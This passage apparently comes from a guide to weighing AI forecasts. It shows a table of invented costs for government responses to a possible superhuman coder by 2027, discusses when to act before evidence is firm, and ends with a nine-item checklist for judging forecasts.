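Suppose a government is preparing for a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. The costs here are invented:

| Decision | Cost of acting if it doesn't arrive | Cost of not acting if it does | Act if the chance is above |
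|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a team that tests new models | $20 million | $980 million | 2% |
| Reserve places on retraining courses | $100 million | $300 million | 25% |
| Freeze hiring of government programmers | $300 million | $450 million | 40% |
| Close public programming courses | $400 million | $100 million | 80% |

The corrections lowered Lifland's probability for that date from 55% to 30%. This would reverse only the hiring freeze. At either probability, the testing team and the retraining places were worth paying for, and closing the courses was a mistake. A flawed model can therefore be good enough for some decisions but not others, and demanding proof before keeping a testing team would be too cautious.

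Claims about harm need evidence too. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can justify almost any precaution by describing a large enough possible catastrophe. The harm from acting too early is also easy to miss, since nobody can count the inventions that a bad rule prevented.

Waiting for better evidence makes sense when it will arrive soon and the response can be put in place quickly. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on the capabilities an AI system demonstrates before release, and labor policy on effects that show up in the economy. But a retraining system takes years to set up, so a government that starts only after layoffs begin will be too late to help the first people who lose their jobs.

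### A checklist

A casual prediction about next year's test scores needs only the first two items and a baseline, but a forecast used to justify a costly or irreversible decision should meet all nine.

| Ask for | Be wary if |
|---|---|
| A checkable claim, with a deadline and a source that will settle it | Two careful readers could disagree about whether it came true |
| Probabilities as numbers, with a range and a separate note on confidence | The author gives one date, or only words such as "likely" |
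| Data and code that outsiders can run | The text and the code differ, or the main conclusion depends on secret evidence |
| A backtest, including a check that the model gives sensible values for the past | The author tested the model only on the data used to build it |
| A simple baseline, such as the recent trend | Nobody explains why the forecast differs from it |
| Results with each key assumption changed in turn | Absurd starting data give nearly the same answer |
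| Interests: who paid, who saw the test answers, what the author hopes readers will do | The funding comes to light after the result |
| Review by someone who tried to break the forecast | The reviewers read only the summary |
| An observation, with a date, that would change the author's mind | Every possible result would fit the forecast |
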